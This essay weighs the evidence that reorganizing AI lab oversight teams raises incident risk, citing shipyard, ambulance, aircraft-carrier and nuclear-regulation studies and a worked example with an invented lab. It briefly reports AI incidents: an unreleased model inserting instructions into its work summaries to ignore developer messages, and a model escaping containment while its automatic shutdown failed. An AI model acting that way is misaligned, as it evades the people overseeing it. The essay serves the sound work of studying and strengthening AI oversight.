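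Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple (1990) studied the American shipyards that built Liberty ships, the mass-produced cargo vessels of the Second World War. They estimated that the shipyards retained only about 75% of their production knowledge from one month to the next. If that rate were typical, a safety team that stopped work for a year would have to start almost from nothing.

*How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (Thompson, 2007) used original records from the US National Archives to account for changes in what the yards were building. It found that the yards had forgotten much less than earlier estimates suggested, and possibly nothing. A yard that switches to an unfamiliar design will take longer to build each ship, and in a model that ignores the switch, that delay will look like forgetting. *Organizational and Individual Learning and Forgetting* criticizes the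 wider literature on similar grounds, arguing that missing data can produce high estimates of forgetting where little has occurred.

Evidence from two aircraft manufacturers also suggests that organizations can keep their know-how through an interruption. The Minneapolis Fed reported that costs rose slightly around the time of a strike at each company and then quickly returned to normal. Supervisors and managers worked on the production line during the strikes, so much of the knowledge remained at the companies. The strikers were also absent only temporarily, so the strikes are a poor guide to the effects of permanent departures.

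Shipyard productivity can also be misleading as evidence about safety. Thompson (1997) found in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* that productivity at one of the largest yards rose partly because quality fell, as measured by the chance that a ship would develop fractures serious enough to threaten its crew. By the usual measure, output per worker, the yard was learning even as its ships became more dangerous. A lab could similarly miss a decline in quality if it judged a new evaluation team by the number of tests it completed.

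### What leaves with a paramedic

The shipyard studies could not distinguish the knowledge lost when workers leave from the skill lost when those who stay get rusty. David and Brachet (2011) separated the two in *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, using records of ambulance crews in Mississippi.

The study measured how long ambulance crews took to get an injured person to a hospital after receiving the call. Records from 1991 onwards showed how many injury calls each paramedic had attended, and the analysis covered about 140,000 calls between 2001 and 2005. Ambulance companies send the nearest available crew, so experienced paramedics do not systematically get the harder cases, unlike experienced people in many other jobs.

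Ambulance companies kept about 70% of their experience from one three-month period to the next, which leaves about 25% of it after a year. The monthly value of r is about 0.89, between the two values in the example above.

David and Brachet then separated the experience of paramedics who were still at the company from that of paramedics who had left. The experience of those who stayed kept 77% of its value each quarter, while the experience of those who had left kept 37%. After a year, the company retains about 35% of what a paramedic who stays had learned, but only 2% of what one who leaves had learned. When a company replaces an average paramedic with a complete beginner, departures account for about 62% of all forgetting, and fading skills account for the rest.

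These high rates had only a small practical effect. A paramedic with 50% more experience delivered patients about 40 seconds sooner, on a journey that averaged 36 minutes. An organization can therefore forget most of what it knows without performing much worse, as long as the basic job is easy to relearn. The study could not measure harm to patients because Mississippi did not systematically collect the necessary hospital records.

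David and Brachet make two general points that bear on AI labs. Losing people does less harm when technology changes quickly, because some of what they knew would soon have been obsolete anyway. It does more harm when the organization has not written down what they knew, because newcomers then have nothing to consult. Which effect matters more probably varies by task. Knowledge of how one model behaves goes out of date quickly, but knowing whom to contact when an alert looks wrong can stay useful for years.

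### Aircraft carriers

US Navy aircraft carriers seem to contradict the reasoning so far. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts spent considerable time aboard several and found them highly reliable despite rapid turnover, as they report in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987). Half of a carrier's officers change every year, and almost all of its crew will have left within about 40 months. The crew, many of them about 20 years old, launch and land jets on a crowded, moving deck, among fuel and live weapons.

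An aircraft carrier that replaces its whole crew in 40 months replaces 2.5% of it each month, close to the 2.35% of nurses who left an average English trust each month. But a hospital with that turnover can still have nurses who have worked there for decades, whereas a carrier keeps almost nobody past 40 months and has to preserve its know-how some other way.

It does so partly through overlapping tours of duty. Sailors arrive and leave continually, even while the ship is deployed, so newcomers always have someone to learn from. Rochlin and colleagues give most weight to the chief petty officers, senior enlisted specialists who often have long careers in one field and move between similar ships. Many officers have also served on other carriers. Many of the people who leave a ship stay in the Navy and bring what they learned to their next ship.

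Training is also continuous. A typical mid-ranking officer is learning the current job, teaching juniors and preparing for the next post at the same time. This is essential because written procedures cover individual tasks in detail but not how to fit them together, which crews learn on the ship.

Redundant checks give the crew a margin for error while they learn. If a newcomer misses one hazard in ten, and an experienced colleague checking separately misses one in twenty, both will miss only one in 200. Two newcomers would both miss one in 100, or a larger share if the same person taught them the same bad habit. Overlapping tours also help, because they make it less likely that both people are new at once.

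Aircraft carriers also let newcomers stop something dangerous before they have built up years of standing with the officers. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck has a duty to halt flights on seeing certain dangers, without asking anyone first. Superiors may criticize the decision afterwards, but they do not punish a false alarm, and they often praise a correct decision in public.

Rochlin and colleagues think turnover even helps in some ways. New officers question how things are done and experienced chiefs defend the existing methods, so the crew keeps re-examining its procedures and is less likely to become complacent. Without such questions, an organization can keep following a procedure after the reason for it is gone. *Organizing for Reliability* retells an old story about a gun crew whose drill included a step that nobody could explain, until a First World War veteran recognized it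 as holding the horses, which the crew no longer used.

Before each deployment, a carrier's crew spends many weeks practicing, first with single aircraft and then with more and more at once. The researchers also saw what happened when the Navy cut this period by two weeks on one ship to save money. The crew had to finish training during a demanding exercise at sea. They managed it, but the risks to people and equipment were visibly higher, and morale suffered. This is only one case, and the researchers relied on their own judgment of the risk, but it suggests that carriers withstand high turnover because their crews prepare for it, and that shortening the preparation makes the ships more dangerous.

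This evidence is much weaker than that from the hospital studies. Rochlin and colleagues chose carriers because they were reliable, and did not compare ships with high and low turnover. *Organizing for Reliability* adds that flight operations are only part of what a carrier does, and that the units in the original research may not represent the whole organization. The carrier research shows that high turnover and high reliability can coexist, but it does not establish which of the carriers' practices is responsible.

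### Which of these an AI lab has

| On a carrier | At an AI lab |
|---|---|
| Long-serving specialists | Few, because the labs are young: OpenAI dates from 2015 and Anthropic from 2021 |
| Experience from similar ships | Some, as safety researchers move between labs and outside evaluators work with several |
| Staggered arrivals and departures | Unreliable, because resignations often come in clusters |
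| Constant training of the crew | Unclear; OpenAI tests its monitors with simulated attacks, but that may not exercise the people who respond |
| Several people checking the same thing | Partly, through layers of automated monitors, staff on call and outside evaluators |
| Anyone can halt operations | Partly; OpenAI was still clarifying who may stop a run after the Hugging Face breach |

Labs come closest on redundancy, and they can add more with software, which stays in place when staff leave. But people still have to maintain automated monitors and judge the unclear cases. If those people leave together, several layers of checking may weaken at once.

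Labs look weakest at staggering turnover, because they cannot schedule resignations the way the Navy schedules most sailors' departures. Several senior safety staff left OpenAI within a few weeks in July 2026. But a lab can choose when to reorganize, so it can avoid moving the remaining staff just after others have left.

Experience also transfers less well between AI labs than between ships. Sailors share ranks, terminology and many procedures across the fleet, so a chief can start teaching soon after coming aboard. Each AI lab has built its own monitoring tools and keeps many of the details secret, so a researcher who changes labs brings good general judgment but has to learn from scratch which alerts matter.

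Frequent practice is the hardest of an aircraft carrier crew's advantages for an AI lab to copy. A crew can launch and land aircraft many times a day and see at once whether each attempt went well, so a newcomer can gain a lot of experience in a month. A lab trains only a few frontier models a year, and each behaves somewhat differently from the last. Someone who joins the oversight team halfway through a training run may never have seen one go wrong. Past and simulated incidents can supply some of the missing practice if the lab has kept good records and someone has time to teach from them.

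## Estimating the added risk at an AI lab

Nobody has measured how reorganizing oversight changes the incident rate at an AI lab, so an executive who wants a number has to borrow from hospitals, reactors and software projects. The argument for doing so has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some reorganizations and staff losses raise incident rates in other industries.
2. They do so through overload, unclear duties, weaker vetoes, distraction and lost knowledge, all of which can occur at AI labs.
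3. Nothing at an AI lab cancels these effects.
4. So a lab's incident rate is higher while it reorganizes its oversight.

All three premises face good objections, and the conclusion survives only in a weaker form.

### Do reorganizations raise incident rates elsewhere?

Most of the reorganizations in the statistical studies did little measurable harm. Deaths did not rise after hospital mergers, and rail accidents fell after privatization. Complications rose by 25% at the private equity hospitals, but citing only that result would be selective. The studies also concern changes of ownership, whereas a lab that reorganizes its safety staff usually keeps the same owner.

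But the premise is only that some changes do harm, and research on staff departures is closer to a lab's situation than research on changes of ownership. Deaths seem to rise at teaching hospitals each July, when new trainees replace experienced ones, even though the owner and the number of doctors stay the same. The best merger studies can't show whether the transition does harm, because they leave that period out.

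The objection does show that a lab shouldn't treat all changes alike. Renaming a department probably has no effect on safety. Losing a third of the people who answer alerts looks much more like the changes that did harm.

### Could the same things happen at a lab?

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI labs share the organizational weaknesses behind the Challenger disaster, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. "Normalization of deviance" is the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for an organization repeatedly breaking a safety norm without bad consequences and coming to regard the breach as normal.

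The paper describes four mechanisms: pressure to produce, treating past success as proof of safety, information that doesn't pass between departments, and overseers who lose their independence. Boeing is an example of the last. Before the 737 MAX crashes, its own employees did much of the certification work that the American aviation regulator nominally oversaw. Barkett and colleagues see the same arrangement at AI labs, which write their own safety rules, run the tests and enforce the results.

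These mechanisms work slowly, whether or not a lab is reorganizing. If the paper is right, labs have a higher incident rate all the time, not specifically during a reorganization. A reorganization matters to the paper's argument mainly when it changes reporting lines, because that can block information or make the people who check a model dependent on the people who build it.

Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their cases show "how the dynamics operate, not how often they end in failure", and that resignations and revised safety policies could be signs of labs learning under difficult conditions. They suggest checking whether labs revise their policies after new safety evidence, which would indicate learning, or after competitive events, which would indicate drift. By that test, OpenAI's move to clarify its escalation rules after the Hugging Face breach looks like learning. Its July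 merger of safety with research is harder to classify, since the stated reason was a faster pace of training.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) points out that senior managers make the major decisions about risk, but the people who create and notice it work several levels below them. That is a reason to expect trouble when a reorganization changes who sits between the two groups.

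Evidence on how well labs handle this is thin. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that 8 of 12 developers scored 10% or lower on risk culture, but it based its scores on what companies had written. It gave xAI 50% for a commitment that included the statement that the company "seriously considers safety and security". xAI received a failing grade in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Much better evidence would come from audits that check whether a lab's staff actively look for hidden faults, and not just whether it has policies, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends.

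Labs may also be so used to upheaval that one more change makes little difference. A company with few long-serving employees has less experience to lose. Willison (2025) noted that OpenAI grew from 1,000 to 3,000 people in just over a year, and that Calvin French-Owen, who worked there during that time, ended up in "the top 30% by tenure". David Robinson was "among the longest-tenured employees at the company" after three and a half years, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026).

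On the other hand, each veteran who leaves takes a larger share of it. Both figures also describe the whole company, and the staff who answer alerts may have worked there for more or less time. It is reasonable to expect a high incident rate at a young lab in normal times and to be unsure how much a reorganization adds.

### What might cancel the effect

AI labs have automatic safeguards with no equivalent in hospitals. OpenAI's detectors keep monitoring a model's internal activity no matter how many people resign. Its Control Room covers every research job in which a model produces output. OpenAI built the Control Room to keep working when other systems fail, and to stop the models if the Control Room itself fails.

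OpenAI's 30-minute rule for the most serious alarms also protects a new or confused team, because the default is to pause. If staff follow the rule, inexperience leads to unnecessary pauses, which delay work but don't reduce safety.

These tools probably cancel only part of the harm. People decide which runs the monitors cover, and before August 2026 OpenAI had left out some runs that used tools. People also have to act on the alarms, and on September 20 they did so about two hours after someone had begun looking, though the alert may not have been serious enough for the 30-minute rule to apply.

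Layers of protection that rely on the same information can fail together much more often than independent layers. Suppose monitors, staff on call and outside evaluators each miss 10% of dangerous cases, independently of one another. All three would then miss the same case only 1 time in 1,000. But suppose they all rely on the same activity logs, and after the engineer who maintained the logs leaves, the logs are wrong in 1% of cases, which all three layers then miss. Together, the layers would now miss about 1 case in 91, although each layer's own miss rate would rise only from 10% to about 11%.

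Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, warn that multiplying the failure rates of separate components can give an organization a false sense of control. They argue that accidents often come from how people and equipment interact, sometimes when no component has failed. They also reject the idea that AI is too novel for ordinary safety engineering.

### Higher than what?

Reorganizing can do harm without raising the incident rate above what it would have been otherwise. Mark Chen said OpenAI's July merger would bring safety into decisions about models and launches earlier and more directly (苗, 2026, *三大巨头接连翻车，大模型的安全防线怎么总绷不住？*). If the old arrangement was failing under the faster pace of training, incidents would have risen without any reorganization, and the fair comparison is between the rate after the reorganization and that rising rate.

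This is a good reason to reorganize, but it does not make the transition safe. A lab can often choose when to start and how many people to move at once. The argument therefore gives a lab reason to expect a temporary rise in risk, of unknown size, only if the reorganization takes people, authority or attention away from oversight and nothing replaces them.

### How labs differ from older industries

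Some differences make a lab's reorganization look riskier than a reactor's. The first is that labs are regulated less strictly. The European Union has been able to order a model off its market since August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability*), but that power can't prevent harm a model does during training, before it reaches the market.

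Rapid model turnover makes the estimate less certain but doesn't clearly raise or lower it. A lab's next model may behave quite differently from its last, whereas a hospital's patients in July are much like its patients in June. OpenAI cites the "emergent complexity" of each new level of capability as a reason safety cases for AI are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

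Labs also have no agreed way to count incidents or exposure. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased model had inserted instructions into the summaries it wrote of its work, including directions to ignore messages from developers. OpenAI found 27 affected summaries and published them as one incident, Fried and Sabin reported, but another lab might have counted 27 incidents. Dividing incidents by model runs doesn't give a comparable rate either, because one run may last a minute and another several days.

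Some gaps between AI and older industries don't come from the technology. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) separates problems that challenge established risk management from failures to carry out practices that people already seem to agree on. Exposure is difficult to measure with AI, but leaving a safety post empty is an ordinary management failure.

Detailed logs are a lab's main advantage over a hospital, which cannot replay last month on a ward to see which errors the staff missed. A lab can run a better monitor over old records, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face breach, and correct its earlier count of errors. This helps only if the lab recorded the right things and kept the records.

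### A worked example

Larkfield and its figures are invented for illustration. Suppose this lab normally has 0.5 incidents a month and takes four months to reorganize its oversight. The multiplier is the incident rate during the reorganization divided by the normal rate.

added incidents = base rate × (multiplier − 1) × months

| Multiplier | Calculation | Added incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 × 0 × 4 | 0 |
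| 1.25 | 0.5 × 0.25 × 4 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 × 1 × 4 | 2 |

A multiplier of 1 means no change, which fits the average hospital merger and perhaps the reactor sales. The multiplier could also be below 1 if the reorganization quickly closes a gap between teams. At 0.8, Larkfield would expect 0.4 fewer incidents.

The middle value matches the rise in complications at private equity hospitals. That estimate covers up to three years under a new owner rather than four months of upheaval, so it is a rough guide at best. Departures were linked to much smaller increases in deaths, about 1% for a month of high nurse turnover and 4% to 12% for the July changeover.

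Death rates probably understate the increase in staff errors, because most patients who die would have died anyway. If errors cause 5% of hospital deaths, a 4% rise in all deaths would mean an 80% rise in deaths from errors. A lab's incidents are failures of safeguards, so they are more like hospital errors than hospital deaths.

That reasoning is one argument for including a multiplier of 2, but no study here establishes that risk doubles. Infections after certain operations doubled at the private equity hospitals, but there were so few cases that chance could explain the increase. A doubling is best treated as a stress test for a lab that loses several experienced people at once and has nobody to cover for them, and the actual increase could be larger.

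Larkfield's executives could combine the three values by giving each a probability. If they choose 50% for no change, 35% for a multiplier of 1.25 and 15% for a doubling, the expected number of added incidents is 0.175 + 0.3, or about 0.5. Nearly two thirds of that comes from the doubling, which has the least evidence behind it. Cutting its probability to 5% and moving the other 10 percentage points to no change would reduce the total to about 0.3. The calculation shows which assumption matters most, but its result is little more reliable than the guesses it uses.

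The base rate is just as uncertain. OpenAI's 19 published cases would average about 1.6 a month if spread over a year, but most happened in May or June, so the rate in those two months was at least five a month. A lab that took its base rate from those two months would get an estimate several times larger than one that used the whole year.

Frequent changes also make it hard to find a normal period to measure. 苗 counts Johannes Heidecke as the sixth senior safety leader to leave OpenAI in two years, an average of one every four months. If a team takes four months to settle after each departure, OpenAI had hardly any normal periods in those two years.

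### When severity matters more than frequency

A reorganization could make incidents much worse without changing how many occur. For example, an overloaded team may take hours to stop an agent that it would once have stopped in minutes.

Suppose Larkfield scores the harm from a minor incident as 1 and from a severe one as 100, and that 2% of its incidents are normally severe. Two incidents in four months then have an expected harm of 2 × (0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 100), or about 6. If the reorganization doubles the number of incidents, expected harm rises to about 12. Expected harm also rises to about 12 if Larkfield still has two incidents but slower responses make 5% of them severe, and the incident count alone would not show that increase.

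The incidents in OpenAI's record vary in severity. The July breach affected Hugging Face and four other services, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. A simple tally would count it the same as an incident in which a model invented some missing data. If failures grow in scale as models become more capable, as Robinson argued, a multiplier based on old incidents will understate the harm from new ones.

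The scores are a matter of judgment, and scoring a severe incident at 1,000 instead of 100 would make it dominate the calculation. Larkfield would do better to estimate minor and severe incidents separately than to combine them in an average, which obscures the choice of scores.

### What a lab could detect

Larkfield could skip the borrowed multipliers and simply watch its own incident count. The trouble is that small counts vary a lot by chance. If incidents occur independently at a steady rate and a lab expects m of them, the probability of exactly k is given by the Poisson formula:

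P(k) = e^(−m) × m^k / k!

With a one-sided 5% test, the lab raises an alarm only if a count at least as high as the one it observed would occur less than 5% of the time without any real increase. Larkfield expects 2 incidents in four months. Five or more would occur by chance 5.3% of the time, so it has to set the alarm at 6. If the true rate doubles to 4 incidents in four months, Larkfield will record 6 or more only about 21% of the time.

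| Incidents expected with no change | Alarm at | Chance of detecting a 25% rise | Chance of detecting a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 or more | 4% | 21% |
| 6 | 11 or more | 14% | 65% |
| 10 | 16 or more | 19% | 84% |

A 25% rise is very hard to detect at this scale. To have an 80% chance of detecting one, a lab would need to track incidents for long enough to expect roughly 110 of them, which would take Larkfield about 18 years.

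Waiting longer doesn't make a temporary rise easier to detect. Larkfield normally expects 6 incidents over a full year. If the rate doubles for only four months, the expected total is 8, compared with 12 if it doubled all year. The chance of reaching the alarm at 11 is then about 18%, slightly lower than the chance of an alarm after four months, because the eight normal months dilute the increase.

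These figures are also optimistic because they assume that Larkfield knows its normal incident rate exactly, though it would have to estimate that rate from a few earlier incidents. They also assume that incidents are independent, but one faulty network setting can cause several in a week, which would set off false alarms about the reorganization.

Three months without a recorded incident is therefore weak evidence that the risk has not risen. At its usual rate, Larkfield expects 1.5 incidents in that time and has a 22% chance of recording none. That chance falls to 15% if the rate has risen by 25% and to 5% if it has doubled, so an empty log is some evidence against a doubling but hardly any against a smaller rise. If the rate has doubled but damaged monitoring catches only half the share of incidents it used to, the chance of an empty log is again 22%.

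The incident log for a quarter may also be incomplete when the quarter ends. Fried and Sabin reported that one of the incidents OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 dated from the previous October. A lab has to track something it can measure more often than incidents, such as how long staff take to answer test alerts, if it wants to know how a reorganization is going while it can still change course.

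## Handing over every oversight duty

A lab is unlikely to learn from its incident log in time that a reorganization has gone wrong. But before reorganizing, it can check that every oversight duty will pass to someone able to do it. Hazardous industries do this through a process called management of organizational change, which treats a reorganization much like a change of equipment.

*Organisational change and major accident hazards* (2003), from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), divides the work of managing organisational change into three steps. It covers oil, gas and chemical sites, railways and nuclear installations, and applies to mergers, job cuts, new reporting lines and even the replacement of one key person. HSE points out that a company can also change without anyone deciding to change it, for instance when its workforce ages. A run of resignations changes an AI lab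 in the same unplanned way.

### Getting organized

HSE's first step is to put someone in charge of the safety of the change. It recommends a senior, highly influential manager who can make sure the safety work gets enough people and attention. At a lab, this manager should preferably not be the executive who most wants the reorganization finished.

The effort needed to assess a change depends on the hazard. HSE suggests sorting changes into categories, with more senior approval for those that matter more to safety. Renaming a team might need only a short note, while moving the authority to stop a training run would need a full assessment. HSE also recommends keeping a register of who does what to control each hazard, so that a company that changes often doesn't have to start over each time.

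Staff should take part in the decisions, because they know how the work is done in practice. HSE concedes that this is difficult given the "emotions and agendas" involved. An evaluator whose post is about to disappear has a motive to exaggerate its importance, but may also be the only person who knows everything the job includes. Managers lose objectivity too, through overwork or enthusiasm for the plan, so HSE advises having independent experts review it.

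OpenAI is introducing a similar check on training runs. Someone from another team looks for flaws in a run's safety case and writes a dissent report, and the training team has to respond, according to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (2026). A lab could ask for the same kind of report on a plan to reorganize oversight.

### Mapping tasks and testing scenarios

In the second step, HSE separates the risks of the new arrangement (end-state risk) from the risks of getting there (transition risk) and recommends two methods for finding them.

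The first is mapping, in which assessors list everyone the change affects, along with each person's tasks and the skills and hours those tasks require. The list includes paperwork, emergency roles and anything else outside the daily job. Assessors then compare the old organization with the new one to find which tasks nobody has inherited, who needs training, and who will have too much to do or two things to do at once.

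Mapping is also a chance to record informal knowledge, which HSE warns is "easy to overlook". People often struggle to list what they know when asked in general terms. An engineer will probably reveal more by talking through the last three alerts that turned out to be serious.

The second method is scenario testing, in which assessors work through how the new organization would handle a foreseeable emergency, either on paper or in an exercise. This catches arrangements that work only on an ordinary day, such as the use of a single control-room operator at Texas City.

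### Making the change

The third step is to make the change, which HSE advises doing in phases. It also advises arranging cover for people who are training or writing procedures, and giving anyone with a new safety duty an experienced person to turn to. Even a reorganization meant to reduce the workforce usually adds work at first, so job cuts should wait until the new arrangements are running. The company decides in advance which conditions must be met before the change goes live, and it stays ready to reverse the change, "however uncomfortable this might be".

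HSE also recommends later reviews because some effects take six months to a year to appear. Even a one-year review can miss a lasting weakness like the one at Longford. A lab would do well to repeat the scenario tests whenever it starts training a substantially more capable model, since the old team's duties may no longer be the right ones.

### A license condition in nuclear power

British law requires nuclear operators to do this. As HSE described it in 2003, Licence Condition 36 requires them to control "any change to its organisational structure or resources which may affect safety". For the most significant changes, an operator needed the regulator's agreement beforehand and had to document that it would keep risks under control during and after the change. Breaking a licence condition is an offence. The Office for Nuclear Regulation has since replaced HSE as the regulator.

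The International Atomic Energy Agency has a similar standard, although national regulators have to enforce it. Its 2016 requirements on leadership and management for safety call on nuclear organizations to identify and analyze changes that could significantly affect safety, including the cumulative effects of minor ones. A lab can easily miss cumulative effects if it considers each resignation separately.

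AI labs don't need a regulator's permission to reorganize. A board could partly make up for this by requiring executives to get its approval before changing who can stop a model.

### Does it work?

There is little direct evidence that management of organizational change reduces accidents. HSE's guidance cites the fires at Hickson & Welch, but one accident shows only what can go wrong without an assessment, not how often an assessment would prevent it. HSE wrote in 2003 that there was a lack of "robust, generally accepted approaches" to making such changes safely. Comparing companies that use the practice with those that don't wouldn't show whether it works either, because careful companies probably have fewer accidents anyway.

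Texas City provides a partial test. Formal assessments there correctly called for a second operator, but they protected nobody because managers did not act on them where it mattered. To prevent this, HSE recommends reporting progress on every action to senior management and completing the necessary ones before key changes take effect.

Researchers have better measurements of a narrower task, the handover of patients between hospital doctors at the end of a shift. In 2014, Amy Starmer and colleagues reported on nine pediatric training programs in the United States and Canada that had introduced a structured handover, with training and a standard format for what doctors said and wrote. Medical errors fell by 23% and preventable harm to patients by 30%. The study had no comparison hospitals, and doctors hand over patients every day, whereas a lab might hand over a veto once in two years. The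 results are still a fairly good reason to prefer a structured handover to an informal one.

The practice takes up senior people's time when they are already busy, and it can delay a reorganization that would itself make the lab safer. These drawbacks are a reason to scale the effort to the change, as HSE recommends, rather than skip it.

### A duty table for Larkfield

Suppose that Larkfield is dissolving its central evaluation team while a former deputy serves as acting head of safety, and that its two monitoring engineers leave in two weeks. A first attempt at mapping five of its duties might look like this:

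| Duty | Old owner | New owner | Deputy | Unwritten knowledge | Handover test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack evaluation | Head of evaluations | Tester in the coding group | Second tester | Which tasks score low only because a tool crashes | Repeat the last evaluation and find a planted fault |
| Night alerts | Monitoring engineers | Research engineer on call | Acting head of safety | Which of two similar alerts is harmless | Stop a dummy job after an unannounced alert |
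| Veto over a training run | Head of safety | Acting head of safety | Head of security | Why two borderline runs went ahead | Decide old cases without seeing the original decisions |
| Board briefing | Head of safety | Acting head of safety | General counsel | Which doubts never reached the slides | Brief a director, who then restates the main uncertainties |
| Contact with outside evaluators | Head of evaluations | Acting head of safety | General counsel | What access the lab promised in conversation | Evaluators confirm the list of open requests |

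Every box in the table has an entry, but the acting head of safety appears in four of the five rows. One person might manage any of these duties separately, but not all of them on the night before a board meeting, when the acting head is finishing the briefing, answering an evaluator's last questions and backing up the engineer on call. The table also leaves out the acting head's previous job as deputy, which someone now has to take over.

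Larkfield could assign contact with evaluators to one of the former evaluation managers and name a second engineer as deputy for night alerts. The real table should also list people's names as well as job titles.

The handover tests matter more than the signatures, because a new owner who has read the instructions may believe the handover is complete when it isn't. Repeating an old evaluation shows whether the tester can run it, and the planted fault shows whether the tester would notice a bad result. The new owner of the veto doesn't have to make the same decisions as the old one, but if they disagree about past runs, the lab should find out why before the new owner has to decide a live case.

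### A severe alert in the first week

Larkfield now tests its original table against a night when something goes wrong. Its monitoring resembles OpenAI's, which aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity, according to SmarterX's *OpenAI pauses frontier AI training*. Larkfield also has a rule from OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines that automatically pauses training if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.

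At 3:00 a.m. on Wednesday, an agent in training finds a way onto the internet. At 3:20 the system pages the research engineer on call. The engineer acknowledges the alert at 3:23, which cancels the automatic pause, and sees that a computing cluster restarted at 3:05. A handover note covers the harmless alert that restarts set off, but not a nearly identical alert that is always serious.

The engineer is uneasy and phones the deputy, the acting head of safety, who is on a flight to the board meeting. Nobody has told the engineer whether an on-call engineer may stop a run alone. The run also belongs to the engineer's manager, and a false alarm would waste a night of expensive computing. The engineer decides to wait until morning.

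Nobody in this story broke a rule or ignored an alert. OpenAI's September 20 incident also went wrong after someone had acknowledged the alert. The automatic shutdown failed, and a person eventually had to stop the run by hand (TechSpot, *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch failed*, 2026). A rule that pauses training only when nobody acknowledges an alert would probably not have helped.

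The exercise suggests several fixes. The timer should keep running until someone records a decision, so that a run pauses at 3:50 unless the engineer has established that the alarm is false. The engineer needs written authority to stop the run alone, and a promise that they won't be punished if the alarm proves false. The deputy should be someone other than the acting head, preferably in a time zone where it is daytime. One of the departing engineers could stay available by phone for the first few weeks.

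Larkfield should then repeat the exercise for real with a harmless job, without warning the staff which night it will happen, because people who helped write the table will do well in a rehearsal they expect. On some nights the testers should disable the automatic stop to find out whether the engineer can stop the job by hand. If staff can't stop it within the time limit, Larkfield isn't ready to let the old team go.

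### Three entries in OpenAI's framework

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework shows how quickly a list of responsible posts can go out of date. When OpenAI published it on May 28, 2026, seven posts or groups could propose updates: the Safety Advisory Group, the Head of Safety Systems, the Head of Preparedness, the Chief Information Security Officer, the Chief Compliance Officer, the General Counsel and executive leadership. The first three work mainly on AI safety, and July's departures and restructuring may have affected all three.

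The succession is clearest for the duties of the Head of Safety Systems. Stan reported that Saachi Jain took over as interim head in July. By mid-August OpenAI was calling Jain its "head of safety", which may or may not be the same post.

It is unclear whether OpenAI's Head of Preparedness post is filled, vacant or abolished. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, an earlier holder, gave it up in 2025 and became an intern on a team working on healthcare, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. OpenAI's August 2026 statement to Constantin about the disputed Preparedness team did not mention the post.

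The Safety Advisory Group still had a role in the autumn, but its leadership may have changed. Sandhini Agarwal chaired it in spring 2025 and left OpenAI in July 2026, Axios reported. It is unclear whether Agarwal was still chair by then.

There are no known substantive changes to the framework's text since July. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' policy pages, recorded an edit to the framework's webpage in September, but it affected only formatting and links. The list of posts is in a separate document, so it could change without an edit to the webpage.

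The framework's section on responsibility is a bigger problem than these three entries. It names two OpenAI companies and one board of directors, then refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more detail. OpenAI has been rewriting that document since August, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), so outsiders have to rely on a text under revision to find out who is responsible for what. OpenAI may well keep a better list internally. A short, dated annex listing current post-holders would let it update the public version without revising the whole framework.

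### What the law requires when responsibilities change

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and describe the internal governance that puts it into practice. The law has no equivalent of Licence Condition 36, so a lab can reorganize without assessing the change or asking anyone's permission. If the reorganization leads the lab to make a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

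Reorganizing can also affect who has legal protection. The California law protects whistleblowers whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. If Larkfield moves a tester into the coding group and rewrites the job description, the tester's protection could be open to dispute. Larkfield can avoid this by recording the safety duty in the new description.

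The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but it goes further on responsibilities. Companies that sign it commit to defining who is responsible for systemic risks (large-scale harms from the most capable models) at every level of the organization, and to giving those people adequate resources. The Code treats overseeing a risk, owning it, monitoring it and providing independent assurance as separate responsibilities. If a reorganization makes a signatory's published account of these responsibilities wrong, the signatory must correct it, and must give the EU's AI Office the updated framework within five business days.

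OpenAI's framework divides these duties between two companies. OpenAI OpCo is responsible for complying with the California law, and OpenAI Ireland, overseen by its own board, is responsible for complying with the Code. A restructuring in San Francisco could therefore leave the Irish directors overseeing an arrangement that no longer exists, unless someone is responsible for telling them about the change. OpenAI has committed to presenting material updates to both the Irish board and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI's legal department oversees this process and decides which updates are necessary.

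In both jurisdictions, a lab can complete the paperwork after changing its oversight. A British nuclear operator has to justify a change before making it, so it can catch problems, such as having nobody to answer night alerts, before the change takes effect.

### Safety staff inside research or apart from it

A lab also has to decide whom its safety staff should report to. If they work inside the research organization, they hear about risky experiments early, while changes are still easy to make. Some safety work is also research, and people can't easily improve how a model behaves if they have no part in training it.

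A separate safety department can lose influence even if it keeps all its formal powers. Researchers may stop inviting its staff to meetings, or come to regard safety as somebody else's job. A poorly informed department will tend to refuse the wrong things, or refuse too late.

The argument for separating safety teams from research concerns how disputes between them are settled. OpenAI's safety teams report to Mia Glaese, who reports to chief research officer Mark Chen, as aidatumpoint points out in *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*. A dispute over the speed of training and the strength of the safeguards can therefore end inside the research organization, before the chief executive hears of it. NASA's safety staff were in a comparable position before the loss of Columbia, because they depended on the shuttle program for their budget. Safety staff who work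 closely with researchers can also adopt their assumptions, which is harder to notice than pressure from a manager.

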